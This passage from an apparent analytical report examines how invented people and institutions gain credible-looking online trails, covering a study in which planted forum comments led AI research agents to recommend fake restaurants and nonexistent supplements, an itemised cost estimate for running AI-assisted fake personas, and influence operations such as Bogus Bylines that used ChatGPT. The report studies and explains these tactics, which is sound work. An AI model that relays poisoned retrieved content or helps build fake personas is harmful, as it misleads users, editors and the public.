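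A reader would have had trouble spotting the affected reports. One recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin along with several real ones, and cited the altered page in the usual way. Reports that named a fake were generally more similar to the honest report on the same question than honest reports on related questions were to each other. Screening the retrieved pages for unnatural language also failed, because the planted text read more smoothly than real people's comments.

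In a further test, one of the systems answered 460 questions about supplements, many on substances with little reliable evidence behind them. In 10 per cent of its reports, it recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues ran this test after moderators of an online forum on supplements said that people were already planting such content there. The researchers assumed in their experiments that a planted comment stayed up, so we don't know how long one would survive on a well-moderated forum.

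The team counted what the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google cited on the original 176 questions, but did not try to deceive them, because that would have meant publishing false material. Sites that the public can edit made up 12.1 per cent of citations from Google's Gemini agent and 0.4 per cent (three out of 748) from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent appears less exposed to this kind of planting, although an agent can be influenced by a page it doesn't cite.

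Both studies are only indirect evidence about checking a person's identity. Agents in the Cornell Tech study had to give recommendations, not check whether a restaurant named on a forum existed. They might have discovered the fake if told to check. Shah and Ozgur's agents were told to compare sources, and they failed even though several accurate sources contradicted a single false one. An invented person may be harder to detect, because there may be no accurate source to contradict the false trail.

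### The reader or the results

*Synthetic Web* provides good evidence that the reader's skill matters. People and models saw results from the same search tool, and people handled the false article far better. But the false claim usually appeared in one article and the truth in several, so a reader who compared them had a good chance of getting the answer right. The classroom studies also favoured careful readers, who could find an honest account by searching.

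In the Cornell Tech tests, the same system could be fooled far more often on one topic than another. When Co-STORM received the altered page, it named the fake in 89 per cent of its reports on brunch restaurants but only 14 per cent of its product comparisons. For weight-loss supplements, none of the three systems received the altered page, apparently because health authorities and similar sites dominated the search results. No system ever named a fake without having received the altered page.

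Skill and results also affect each other. In the famine example, people got better results when they left out one loaded word, which is a kind of skill. Choosing which sites to trust is another skill, and it can be automated. When Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using sites that the public can edit, they removed the opening for the attack, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score misses much of what is lost, such as first-hand advice from people who have used a product. The loss could matter more to a checker, because a beginner's few honest traces are often on those sites.

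Even a well-chosen source can be wrong. The Lincoln lessons taught students to make good use of Wikipedia, which is sound advice for most subjects. But Zhang and colleagues recall that a single editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went undetected for over a decade. A student who looked up one of those subjects there could have followed the method correctly and still come away with a false belief.

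Whether the checker's skill or the state of the search results matters more therefore depends on whom she is looking up. For an established organisation or a widely reported event, honest material usually exists, and whether she finds it depends mostly on how well she searches. For a private person with an uncommon name, the state of the results matters more, because even a perfect search can return only what somebody has published. If the person is invented and somebody has seeded the results, a skilled checker can at most notice that none of the pages comes from a source with a reputation of its own. She then knows that the search has settled nothing, but she can't tell from it whether she is dealing with an impostor or an honest person nobody has written about.

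## What does it cost to back up a false identity?

An impostor who wants search results to support a false identity has to write the pages, open the accounts and maintain both until a checker looks. Before language models, nearly all of the cost was labor. Three well-documented cases give a rough idea of how much labor was needed, although nobody has published a budget for any of them.

### Three trails built by hand

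Thomas Ryan, the co-founder of a security firm, invented Robin Sage to see how readily people would trust a stranger online. She was supposedly a woman in her twenties who worked for the US Naval Network Warfare Command and had a degree from MIT. The abstract of his conference talk, *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (Black Hat USA, 2010), calls her a "blatantly false identity". Ryan deliberately left clues that she was fake, and he listed the military contractor Blackwater's address as hers.

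The experiment lasted 28 days, according to Dark Reading's *'Robin Sage' Profile Duped Military Intelligence, IT Security Pros*. Ryan maintained three social media profiles and a blog. Sage collected about 300 LinkedIn contacts, and Lockheed and other firms offered her jobs.

Her contacts were probably the most persuasive part of the trail, and they took Ryan little effort because existing contacts attracted new ones. Chris Nickerson, a security tester, accepted her invitation because several colleagues had done so. When he asked around, friends told him they had thought he knew her. He was suspicious within an hour, and another security expert also saw through her quickly, but not everyone did. Ryan's main ongoing task was changing details of her biography whenever somebody questioned them.

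A network of invented Middle East commentators took more work. The Daily Beast's *Right Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed the network in 2020. Its 19 personas, including a supposed risk consultant called "Raphael Badani", had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications over about a year. The operators gave the personas false degrees and careers. They also set up two websites, both on the same day, where most of the personas appeared as contributors.

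Nobody knows how many people ran the network or what they spent. If each column took a day to write and place, the columns alone would have taken more than four months of full-time work, or about five days per persona. An early setback barely slowed the operators. In September 2019, International Policy Digest withdrew one of their articles after criticism of its sourcing. Within days a persona had placed a similar piece in Asia Times, and by November another persona was writing for the Digest.

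Zhemao, a Chinese Wikipedia editor, kept up the longest effort, and her false Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* credits her with 206 invented articles, additions to hundreds more, and several million words. If that means three million words in ten years, she averaged about 800 a day. She used at least four accounts, which lent one another credibility, and claimed in her profile to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history. She later wrote that she was a housewife who had finished only high school.

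Zhemao said in her apology that she had created most of the false articles to fill gaps left by her first few, because "in order to tell a lie, you must tell more lies". A fantasy novelist called Yifan found her out in 2022, after a footnote about medieval mining led him to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

### The price of an account

Accounts were cheap before language models could write for them, and researchers now track their price daily. Most platforms require a new user to enter a code texted to a working phone number. Sellers with thousands of numbers will receive the code for a fee. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records these sellers' prices and their stock of verifications for more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. According to the index's *Methodology*, each average gives more weight to sellers with larger stocks.

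The price of a verification varies widely between countries. Over the year to July 2025, it averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

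Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for LinkedIn, the site where a recruiter is most likely to look. Telegram and WhatsApp cost much more, at $0.89 and $1.02. Their accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

That may also be why elections affect only some prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying, though they cannot identify buyers from prices. Laws can also cut supply. After Russia banned registration by third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025.

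The list price understates the real cost, because some attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. If buyers had to pay for failures, a successful verification listed at 26 cents would cost $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. Even the higher figure is far less than a day's wages.

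Ready-made accounts are also cheap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports average prices from under one euro cent on Instagram to about 72 cents on VKontakte, a Russian network. In this annual test for a NATO research centre, the researchers also spent €252 on fake engagement and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from about 30,000 accounts. Because approval from anonymous strangers costs so little to buy, a checker should give it almost no weight.

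An account with an audience costs much more. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) studied 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, roughly 1,500 times the average verification price for X or Instagram. Because the accounts often came with followers, likes and interactions, this price doesn't show what a long history alone would cost. Surfshark (2026), a privacy software company, says prices rise with an account's age but gives no figure for each extra year.

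### Automating the writing

Language models mainly lowered the price of text. In 2023 a developer using the name Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that produced articles and tweets in response to Russian messaging. It took two months to build and cost less than $400 a month to run, according to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023). Wired's report, reprinted in the Dhaka Tribune, gives about $400 as the total cost. Paw never posted the material publicly, so the project showed what it cost to produce but not whether anyone would have believed it.

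A year later, building a propaganda site had become cheap too. In the Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), an employee of NewsGuard, which rates news sites, describes paying a freelance developer $80 and spending $25 on a web address and hosting. Two days later he had a site that rewrote other outlets' stories about Ohio politics. After he changed its instructions, the site began promoting a Senate candidate and turned one woman's obituary into praise for him. Another change made it support his opponent.

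The author kept the site behind a password, so it never had to convince a reader. He estimated running costs at about $5 a month for hosting and $3 or less for the text of 50 to 100 articles a day. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a similar site, which published 53 articles in one day.

Those figures can be compared with Zhemao's case. The Ohio site's articles were supposed to be at least 300 words long, so $3 bought at least 450,000 words a month, and three million words would have cost $20 or less. But the site rewrote separate news stories, which did not have to agree with each other, while Zhemao had to keep a mine, a war and the family ties of several princes consistent across hundreds of pages. The $20 does not include that work, and it would not have given her accounts ten years of edits.

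By 2026 people were making money from this kind of automation. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs but got their articles and pictures from one set of templated prompts. The operators left the prompts visible in the sites' code, along with the price of 4 cents per image. The longest articles had 56 slides with one image each, so their images cost $2.24, nearly all of the widely quoted "less than $2.25" a page.

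AutoBait made money from advertisements, and its articles often made no sense. It is good evidence that one group can run hundreds of sites cheaply, but weak evidence that such sites would satisfy someone checking a career. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports that many of the web addresses had belonged to real sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and one was linked to a financial blogger who had died. The operators paid for these addresses, which came with a history and some existing traffic that they could not generate themselves.

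### Biographies, errands and conversation

Survey researchers need invented people in bulk, and their papers report what the biographies cost. *MetaPersona* (2026) puts the cost of 1,000 profiles at about $2.27, or $8.52 with backstories. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which used a more recent model, reports about 30 cents per profile.

Using a persona costs more than inventing it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer on behalf of many different users. Each attempt at a task cost $1.60 on average, ranging from $0.26 with the cheapest model to $3.26 with the most expensive. These figures are based on list prices, so discounts would lower them. They also include attempts in which the agent did not do everything the user had asked.

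A false identity used to need a person on call to handle its conversations, as Ryan did for Robin Sage. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) automated these conversations to study scammers who befriend their targets over weeks. They created 37 imaginary victims who answered messages, remembered earlier exchanges and sent selfies. One conversation with a scammer lasted 28 days. The language model cost $72.61 a month, or about $2 per persona if divided equally among all 37.

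The San Diego researchers still needed people to oversee the conversations, and they had a limited number of phones to hold them on. The scammers were also easy to convince, because a scammer who thinks he has found a victim wants to keep believing it. A recruiter with doubts about an applicant would ask harder questions and might insist on video, and the study gives no price for that.

The table sets these findings against the older cases.

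| Part of the trail | Cost before | What AI changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A writer's time, up to ten years of it | A short article costs a fraction of a cent | Zhemao; the $105 site |
| Faces | Free if stolen, but traceable to a real person | A new face costs a few cents at most | Badani network; AutoBait |
| Website | Skilled work; no price published for these cases | About $100 and two days | The $105 site |
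| Accounts | Cents to a few dollars | Little, because phone numbers set the price | Verification prices |
| Age | Waiting | Nothing directly; buying a past is possible, but no price by age is published | AutoBait's lapsed addresses |
| Endorsement by others | Free from people who were fooled, plus the work of asking | Asking is cheaper; no price published for a genuine endorsement | Robin Sage; Badani network |
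| Live presence | A person on call | Writing costs about $2 a month; no price published for live video | The 37 imaginary victims |
| Official record | No price published | No saving shown for a genuine entry; forged documents are a separate problem | None |

Operators of fake personas have never had to spend much on faces. The Badani network took photographs of its main persona, a columnist, from a San Diego businessman's blog and his wife's Facebook page. The stolen photographs eventually linked the columnist to the businessman, who had never heard of him. The network used software to generate some of its other faces. A dentist who examined one of them for The Daily Beast said that the two front teeth did not look as if they belonged in that mouth. Generating a face saved the operators hardly any money, but it left no original photograph for a checker to find.

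### One persona and a hundred

Combining these prices gives a rough total for a persona with a website and three social media accounts, kept up for a year. The total is an order-of-magnitude estimate because the sources date from 2024 to 2026 and were written for other purposes. The hourly wage, the hours of supervision and the amount of activity are invented. The estimate also assumes that one developer's work can serve every site, as AutoBait's templates did.

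| Item | Assumption | One persona | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 30 cents each | $0.30 | $30 |
| Pictures | Ten at 4 cents | $0.40 | $40 |
| Writing | 100 short articles at 0.2 cents | $0.20 | $20 |
| Building the website | $80 once, then $25 a site | $105 | $2,580 |
| Hosting | $5 a month | $60 | $6,000 |
| New accounts | Three, at 26 cents an attempt, with 21% of attempts succeeding | $3.71 | $371 |
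| Agent's tasks | One a week at $1.60 | $83.20 | $8,320 |
| Written conversation | $1.96 a month | $23.55 | $2,355 |
| Human supervision | One hour a month at $20 | $240 | $24,000 |
| **Total** | | **$516** | **$43,716** |

The biography, pictures and writing for a single persona cost 90 cents in total, less than 0.2% of the persona's full cost. Producing these parts once took Zhemao ten years and the Badani network's operators months, but a hundred sets now cost $90.

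Other costs rise almost in proportion to the number of personas, because each one needs its own web address, its own tasks and some of a person's attention. Sharing the developer's fee lowers the average cost per persona by only about $79, from $516 to $437.

Supervision is the largest cost and the least certain. Spokoyny and colleagues kept people involved partly to satisfy an ethics review, which a forger would not have to pass. If supervision takes ten minutes a month instead of an hour, the totals fall to $316 and $23,716. If answering suspicious editors' questions takes a second hour each month, the cost of one persona rises to $756.

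Under the original assumptions, 19 personas, as many as the Badani network had, would cost about $8,400 a year. None of that money would pay for the 46 publications that carried their columns. A single persona trying to sell one $1,000 article would meet the forger's cost condition if it succeeded slightly more than half the time.

Replacing the three new accounts with ones that already have an audience, at the median asking price of $157 each, raises the cost of one persona to about $984 and of a hundred to about $90,000. These accounts would then make up more than half of the hundred-persona budget.

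The estimate also leaves out the personas an operator loses, which can be many at once. Twitter suspended Badani's account and 15 others after a single investigation. Running a hundred personas from one system saves labour, but one mistake may lead to the loss of all of them. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, argues that large hosted models are poorly suited to long covert operations because the companies that run them can detect the misuse and shut the whole operation down.

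### Why age is harder to buy

Age is the part of a false identity's trail that automation has helped with least. More computing power can fill the pages of a hundred personas faster, but it cannot give their accounts an earlier opening date, so personas started on Monday will all be one day old on Tuesday.

Fake accounts also have to avoid removal while they age. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement and found that platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of the accounts behind it within five weeks, up from 13 per cent in 2024. If fake accounts faced the same risk every five weeks, fewer than one in a thousand would last a year. At TikTok's removal rate of 4 per cent, about two-thirds would last that long.

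Those accounts were selling likes and comments in bulk, so a persona that posts once a week should attract less notice. The removal rate probably also falls after an account's first few weeks. An operator might still have to start several accounts for each one that reaches a useful age, but at these prices the spares would cost very little.

Letting a persona age is also cheap. Hosting an idle website costs $60 a year in the estimate above, and an idle persona needs few tasks and hardly any supervision. An organised group that plans a year ahead can therefore create many personas and let them age together. The delay matters more to someone who sees an editor's open call on Monday and wants to answer it that week. Their only quick way to give a persona a history is to buy an old account or web address, but that history belonged to somebody else and may not fit. The dead blogger's address,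 for example, would suit a persona who wrote about finance better than one who claimed to be a nurse.

The age of an online profile can help a checker spot a false identity only if she looks at it. Robin Sage attracted contacts and job offers even though she had only recently appeared online. The Badani network's Twitter accounts dated from March or April 2020 and never had more than a few dozen followers, yet editors were still publishing the network's columns that summer.

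## How do invented people get real publications to vouch for them?

When editors ran the Badani network's columns, they gave its personas genuine third-party evidence that the operators could not make themselves. The next editor who looked up the author could find the published column. An invented person can in this way get corroboration from a publication with its own reputation. The first acceptance is the hardest to get, because the first editor has only the persona's own pages to go on.

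Suppose 95 of every 100 editors check an unknown writer's identity and reject invented writers, while the other five accept the article. A forger then needs 20 pitches on average to place a first article. If half of all editors then skip the check because of that byline, the second article takes only about two pitches. Rejections aren't public, so later editors see only the published articles.

Bylines gained in this way are not independent. When a second editor accepts a writer because the first one did, and a third because of the other two, all three bylines depend on the first editor's judgement.

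### Seven writers and almost a hundred articles

Seven invented columnists made up an Iran-linked network that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls Bogus Bylines. According to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, they were mostly presented as Western freelancers interested in human rights and conflict. Most claimed to be American, though one, Noah Lamington, supposedly lived in New Zealand. Several had social media profiles. Ervin B. Hoskins had accounts on four platforms, and Michael Harrison had pages on Medium, X and Facebook.

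OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, including syndicated copies. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. Most were about the war that Iran, Israel and the United States began fighting in early 2026, and they began appearing more often that March.

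Antoniuk counts roughly a dozen outlets, while a Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting, Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, gives at least 20. One British site, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 of the articles, about a fifth of the total, under four of the names, according to an NBC News count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Once a site had published one persona without trouble, the operators had good reason to submit articles there under another name.

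The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* (2026) names several more outlets, including Eurasia Review, Common Dreams and International Policy Digest, which ran a piece by Lamington. The Digest had already published work from the Badani network, and any changes it made afterwards did not keep Lamington out.

### How a column reached Port St. Joe

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column by Hoskins about what the war would mean for Americans. The publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. Mina reports that Adlerstein found the column thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and that because of the long relationship he did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

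Adlerstein's decision seemed reasonable. The publisher of a small weekly can't investigate every contributor, and lateral readers learn to prefer intermediaries with long records. But PeaceVoice had earned his trust by sending good columns, which was evidence that the next column would be good and much weaker evidence that its author was real. To judge whether the author was real, Adlerstein would have had to ask how PeaceVoice knew its writers.

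An editor who looked up Hoskins after that could have found his work on at least three sites that deserve very different weight: the Star, Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos, a progressive American news site.

- The Star had relied on PeaceVoice and made no identity check of its own.
- Daily Kos ran his posts in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but a rule is not a check. These posts were really self-published traces on a well-known domain.
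- Middle East Monitor did not respond when NPR asked for comment, so what it checked, if anything, is unknown.

Three apparently separate endorsements may therefore involve no identity check. Syndication makes this worse because one intermediary's decision can put the same byline in several newspapers.

PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules cover how a column is written, but the Star's readers had been misled about who was behind it. A forger could still comply by writing his own prose, while the rules might exclude an honest contributor who used ChatGPT to tidy her English.

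### What the operators did and what ChatGPT did

The accounts by Mina, Antoniuk and Iran Journal allow a fairly clear division of the work.

| Part of the work | The operators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Opened the social media accounts | Wrote Harrison's professional biography |
| Articles | Supplied drafts and approved changes | Compared drafts with an outlet's submission guidelines and revised them |
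| Pitches | Asked for a covering email once a draft was ready | Wrote the email |
| Social media | Ran the accounts | Generated batches of comments in English and Persian |
| Internal reports | Asked for the reports | Drafted them |

The operators typed their instructions in Persian. It isn't clear how they produced the first drafts. According to Сизов, OpenAI's verification tool indicated that the company's software had generated Hoskins's author photograph in the Star.

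ChatGPT was used for copy-editing and secretarial work. None of these accounts describes it opening a profile, sending a pitch or answering an editor on its own. Bogus Bylines is good evidence that a language model can help an invented writer get published, but it is not a case of an AI agent building an identity trail.

How much AI helped is disputed. OpenAI thought the operation and a Russian one it exposed at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. It compared the seven columnists to "Alice Donovan", a journalist invented for a Russian campaign in 2017. The AI-written biography also had a precedent. LAist reported that an Israeli operation OpenAI exposed in 2024 had used AI to create personas and biographies for fake accounts.

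Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, gives AI more credit. He told NPR that it helped the Iranians write text that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

The Badani network offers a rough test, because it did much the same thing in 2019 and 2020, before tools like ChatGPT were available.

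| | Badani network | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 19 | 7 |
| Articles found | More than 90 | Almost 100 |
| Publications | 46 | About 12 to 20, or more |
| Period | About a year | About 15 months |
| Articles a month | About 8 | About 7 |

On these figures, ChatGPT did not help the Iranian operators place articles any faster, and they reached fewer publications, which favours OpenAI's reading. But the comparison is loose, because investigators may have missed articles in both cases and nobody knows how many people worked on either. A smaller team could have done the same work in 2026. Linvill could also still be right if the earlier network employed fluent English writers, because AI would then have spared the Iranians from having to find some. The model seems to have changed who can run such an operation, and perhaps how many people it takes, but there is no sign that it made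 editors easier to persuade.

### Why borrow from a publication?

The same operators posted batches of comments on social media, and hardly anyone responded. The articles could reach far more people. The Jerusalem Post reports that one outlet that ran them had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, and that some outlets promoted the articles on their own accounts. Follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read an article, and a worse one of how many it persuaded, but the operators' own accounts had no comparable audience.

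Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2 on its 1-to-6 scale of how far influence operations spread. The company sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years: those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

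This helps explain why a business might sell the service. A client can look up a published column and see what they paid for. OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like a commercial firm's campaign for hire, though it could not identify the firm. The operators had reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that both the Iranian and the Russian groups used misleading methods to inflate their results. The count of almost 100 articles is OpenAI's own, so it doesn't depend on the operators' claims.

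The Russian operation shows how a report in one real publication can spread to another country's press and politics. Its operators wrote in an internal report that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had done so, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

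OpenAI warns that these operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. But if the operators' account is right, a reader who looked up the story would have found that the event had happened. Only the identity of whoever had asked for it was false, and neither the Peruvian nor the Polish coverage was likely to expose that.

Some operators take over an existing identity trail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that someone had given Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. According to Mina, the operator used the results in conversations with people who did not know they were dealing with an impersonation. The activist's history was real, so the operator did not have to invent one, but a real activist can find out and object. In Hoskins's case, there was no real person to object. Operators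 can also invent the institution that vouches for someone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes one example, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community".

### Which checks would have worked?

Fact-checking the columns would probably not have exposed their authors. Mina points out that an article can make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who prepared it. An editor could have confirmed every figure in a Hoskins column and still believed that Hoskins was a real person.

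Opinion writing also suits a forger because a column may quote nobody, leaving the editor with no one to call except the author. Victoria Goldiee's pitch to The Local quoted a doctor, whom the publication could ask about her.

Editors would have learned more by examining Hoskins's profiles than by noting that they existed. He said he was American, but the platforms' information about his accounts pointed to activity in Iran. Meta had also removed his Instagram account in August, a month before the Star published him. Neither fact would have proved he was fake, since honest writers travel and sometimes lose accounts, but together they would have justified a phone call. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and relied on it to polish their English, so they might have found a call difficult, though there is no report that any editor tried one.

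Harrison's name alone might have been enough to warn an editor. Iran Journal notes that it had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. If Meta made the name public then, any editor who later searched for it could have found the connection.

Daily Kos made no checks before publication because its community section is open to everyone. Phoning each new member would end that openness, so a simpler fix is for the next editor to treat a community post as self-published.

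Large newsrooms have also failed to spot invented writers. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles published under the name Margaux Blanchard. Сизов describes the articles as probably AI-generated and says editors did not notice at first. Who or what was behind the name remained unclear. Someone at each publication presumably read the articles before they ran, so reading alone was not enough. Speaking to the author live and contacting people who could confirm details of her life or work would have been more likely to expose the false identity.

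Removing a false writer's articles also only partly helps people who check the name later. Middle East Monitor took down its author pages for the personas, while the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR reported on them. A deleted page no longer lends the persona credibility, but unless the publication explains the removal, someone who looks up the name later gets no warning and may take the writer for an honest beginner.

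### Did anybody actually look?

It is fair to object that these cases are weak evidence about lateral reading, because nobody checked. Adlerstein did not look Hoskins up, and Daily Kos had no step at which anyone would have done so. Bogus Bylines contains no example of a trained reader searching carefully and reaching the wrong conclusion.

The objection is right about those editors, but it overlooks how their decisions affected the evidence available to everyone else. Lateral readers rely on work that others have already done, so when a newspaper publishes an author without checking who he is, the next reader relies on a check that never happened. That reader can follow the method correctly and find a Florida newspaper, a British news site and several matching profiles that all appear to confirm the same man's identity.

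A quick search for Hoskins might therefore have made matters worse, much as The Local's first search for Goldiee did, though his outlets were less impressive than hers. Someone who asked what each outlet had checked would have had a better chance of spotting the fabrication, but that takes longer than the minute or so lateral reading usually needs.

The published accounts also leave out the number of pitches that failed. If the operators sent 120 pitches to place almost 100 articles, hardly any editor was checking. If they sent 5,000, about 98 per cent failed, and editors may have rejected some of those after checking the writer in the way Wineburg and McGrew recommend. Without that number, nobody can say how often checking works against invented writers. But a forger who can keep sending pitches with little effort can succeed even if most editors are careful.

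## How are fake institutes, news sites and companies made to look established?

The operators behind Ervin Hoskins had to find editors who would publish him, but an operator who owns the publication doesn't need to. In June 2025, a website posing as that of Armenia's Green Party published an article accusing a French nuclear company of planning to bury waste in an Armenian national park. The article cited "French media reports" and linked to a story Courrier France 24 had published two days earlier. A reader who followed the link, as lateral readers learn to do, would have found what looked like a French news outlet. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* attributes both sites to a single Russian network.

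One operator controls both the claim and the fake institutes, news sites and companies that seem to confirm it. The operator can staff them with invented people or use the names of real people, who may object.

### An institute with borrowed scholars

The International Burke Institute relied mostly on real names to look established. Its website, registered in February 2025, gave a street address in Israel. By July 2026 the site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI, which exposed the operation that August, examined 36 articles the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI does not say how it chose the 36, so the proportion may not hold for the whole site.

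Some of the articles were years old, and others carried the wrong author's name. The institute took a Cambridge University Press study of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor and credited it to a Nottingham professor who specialises in South Asian politics. Less plausibly, it put the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry on an article about migration. She shares a first name with one of the article's three real authors, so whoever filled the page may have confused the two.

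The institute also published reports on individual countries and a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. One report said that Donald Trump had arrived in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world and then given up some of his country's autonomy. An index gives other writers a number to cite, and a citation in someone else's article would be a real third-party trace, though OpenAI mentions no such case.

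The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the institute's articles. They prompted it in Russian to write posts, told it to hide any sign that the operators were Russian, and published the results on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts used the institute's name and logo, while others appeared to belong to ordinary users but did little except share its articles.

OpenAI's models wrote neither the site's articles nor its country reports. Some of the text seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic speaker's draft. An article on Germany calls its three-party government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI can't rule out that another company's model helped. But copying takes almost no effort and machine translation is much older than ChatGPT, so the operators could probably have built most of this site ten years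 earlier. The opening summary of Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* credits ChatGPT with building the institute, which is more than OpenAI's evidence supports.

The promotion achieved little. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but they covered other subjects and only some mentioned the institute. OpenAI rated the operation's reach at the low end of category 3, a category below the Iranian columnists.

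The institute rejects the allegations. It claims to publish original research and to keep a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution", according to the Jerusalem Post. That claim is hard to reconcile with the food chemist's article on migration. Brandt points out that nobody signed the institute's statement and that it names no founder or leader. OpenAI did find signs that a handful of people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

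### Four doctors and one diet app

Companies can also use invented experts to sell products. In 2025 Meta showed European users an advertisement headed "Cardiologist Warns", which cited a gynaecologist called Miranda Harris. It led to an article on a site called Health Insider that quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist and named a fourth doctor as its author. All four endorsed the same diet app, so it seemed to have the support of several independent doctors, but none of them existed, according to Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*.

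Silverman and six partner newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 Meta advertisements and found over 70 invented doctors and health experts, along with fabricated customer reviews and Reddit posts. They traced the marketing to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company behind health apps and supplements, and to its subsidiaries, its partners and companies it had invested in. Some companies in the network also used real doctors' names and faces without permission.

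Unlike the Burke Institute, these doctors had a large audience, because the network paid for advertising. Meta showed the advertisements in the sample more than 400 million times in the European Union between June 2025 and June 2026. Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025 and spent more than €200 million on marketing. A former marketing employee told Silverman that Facebook advertising alone cost between €1.5 million and €2.5 million a month for some products.

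Inventing the doctors would have cost little compared with these sums. At the earlier estimate of $516 a year for a persona with a website and three accounts, 70 would cost about $36,000 a year. Even if AI had made them free, the budget would barely have changed. A doctor in an advertisement probably also needs a less detailed trail than a job applicant, because few readers will look her up. Meta, which sold the advertising, declined to comment on the record and referred Silverman to its published standards.

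### One false news site before and after AI

The clearest evidence of what a language model adds comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet and whose journalists were all fictional. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories. One, that the Ukrainian president had bought luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

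The operators needed ordinary news to surround those stories. Until September 2023, they copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often replaced the source's name with their site's. On about 20 September, they switched to having a language model rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

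After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that decline as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of people working on the site.

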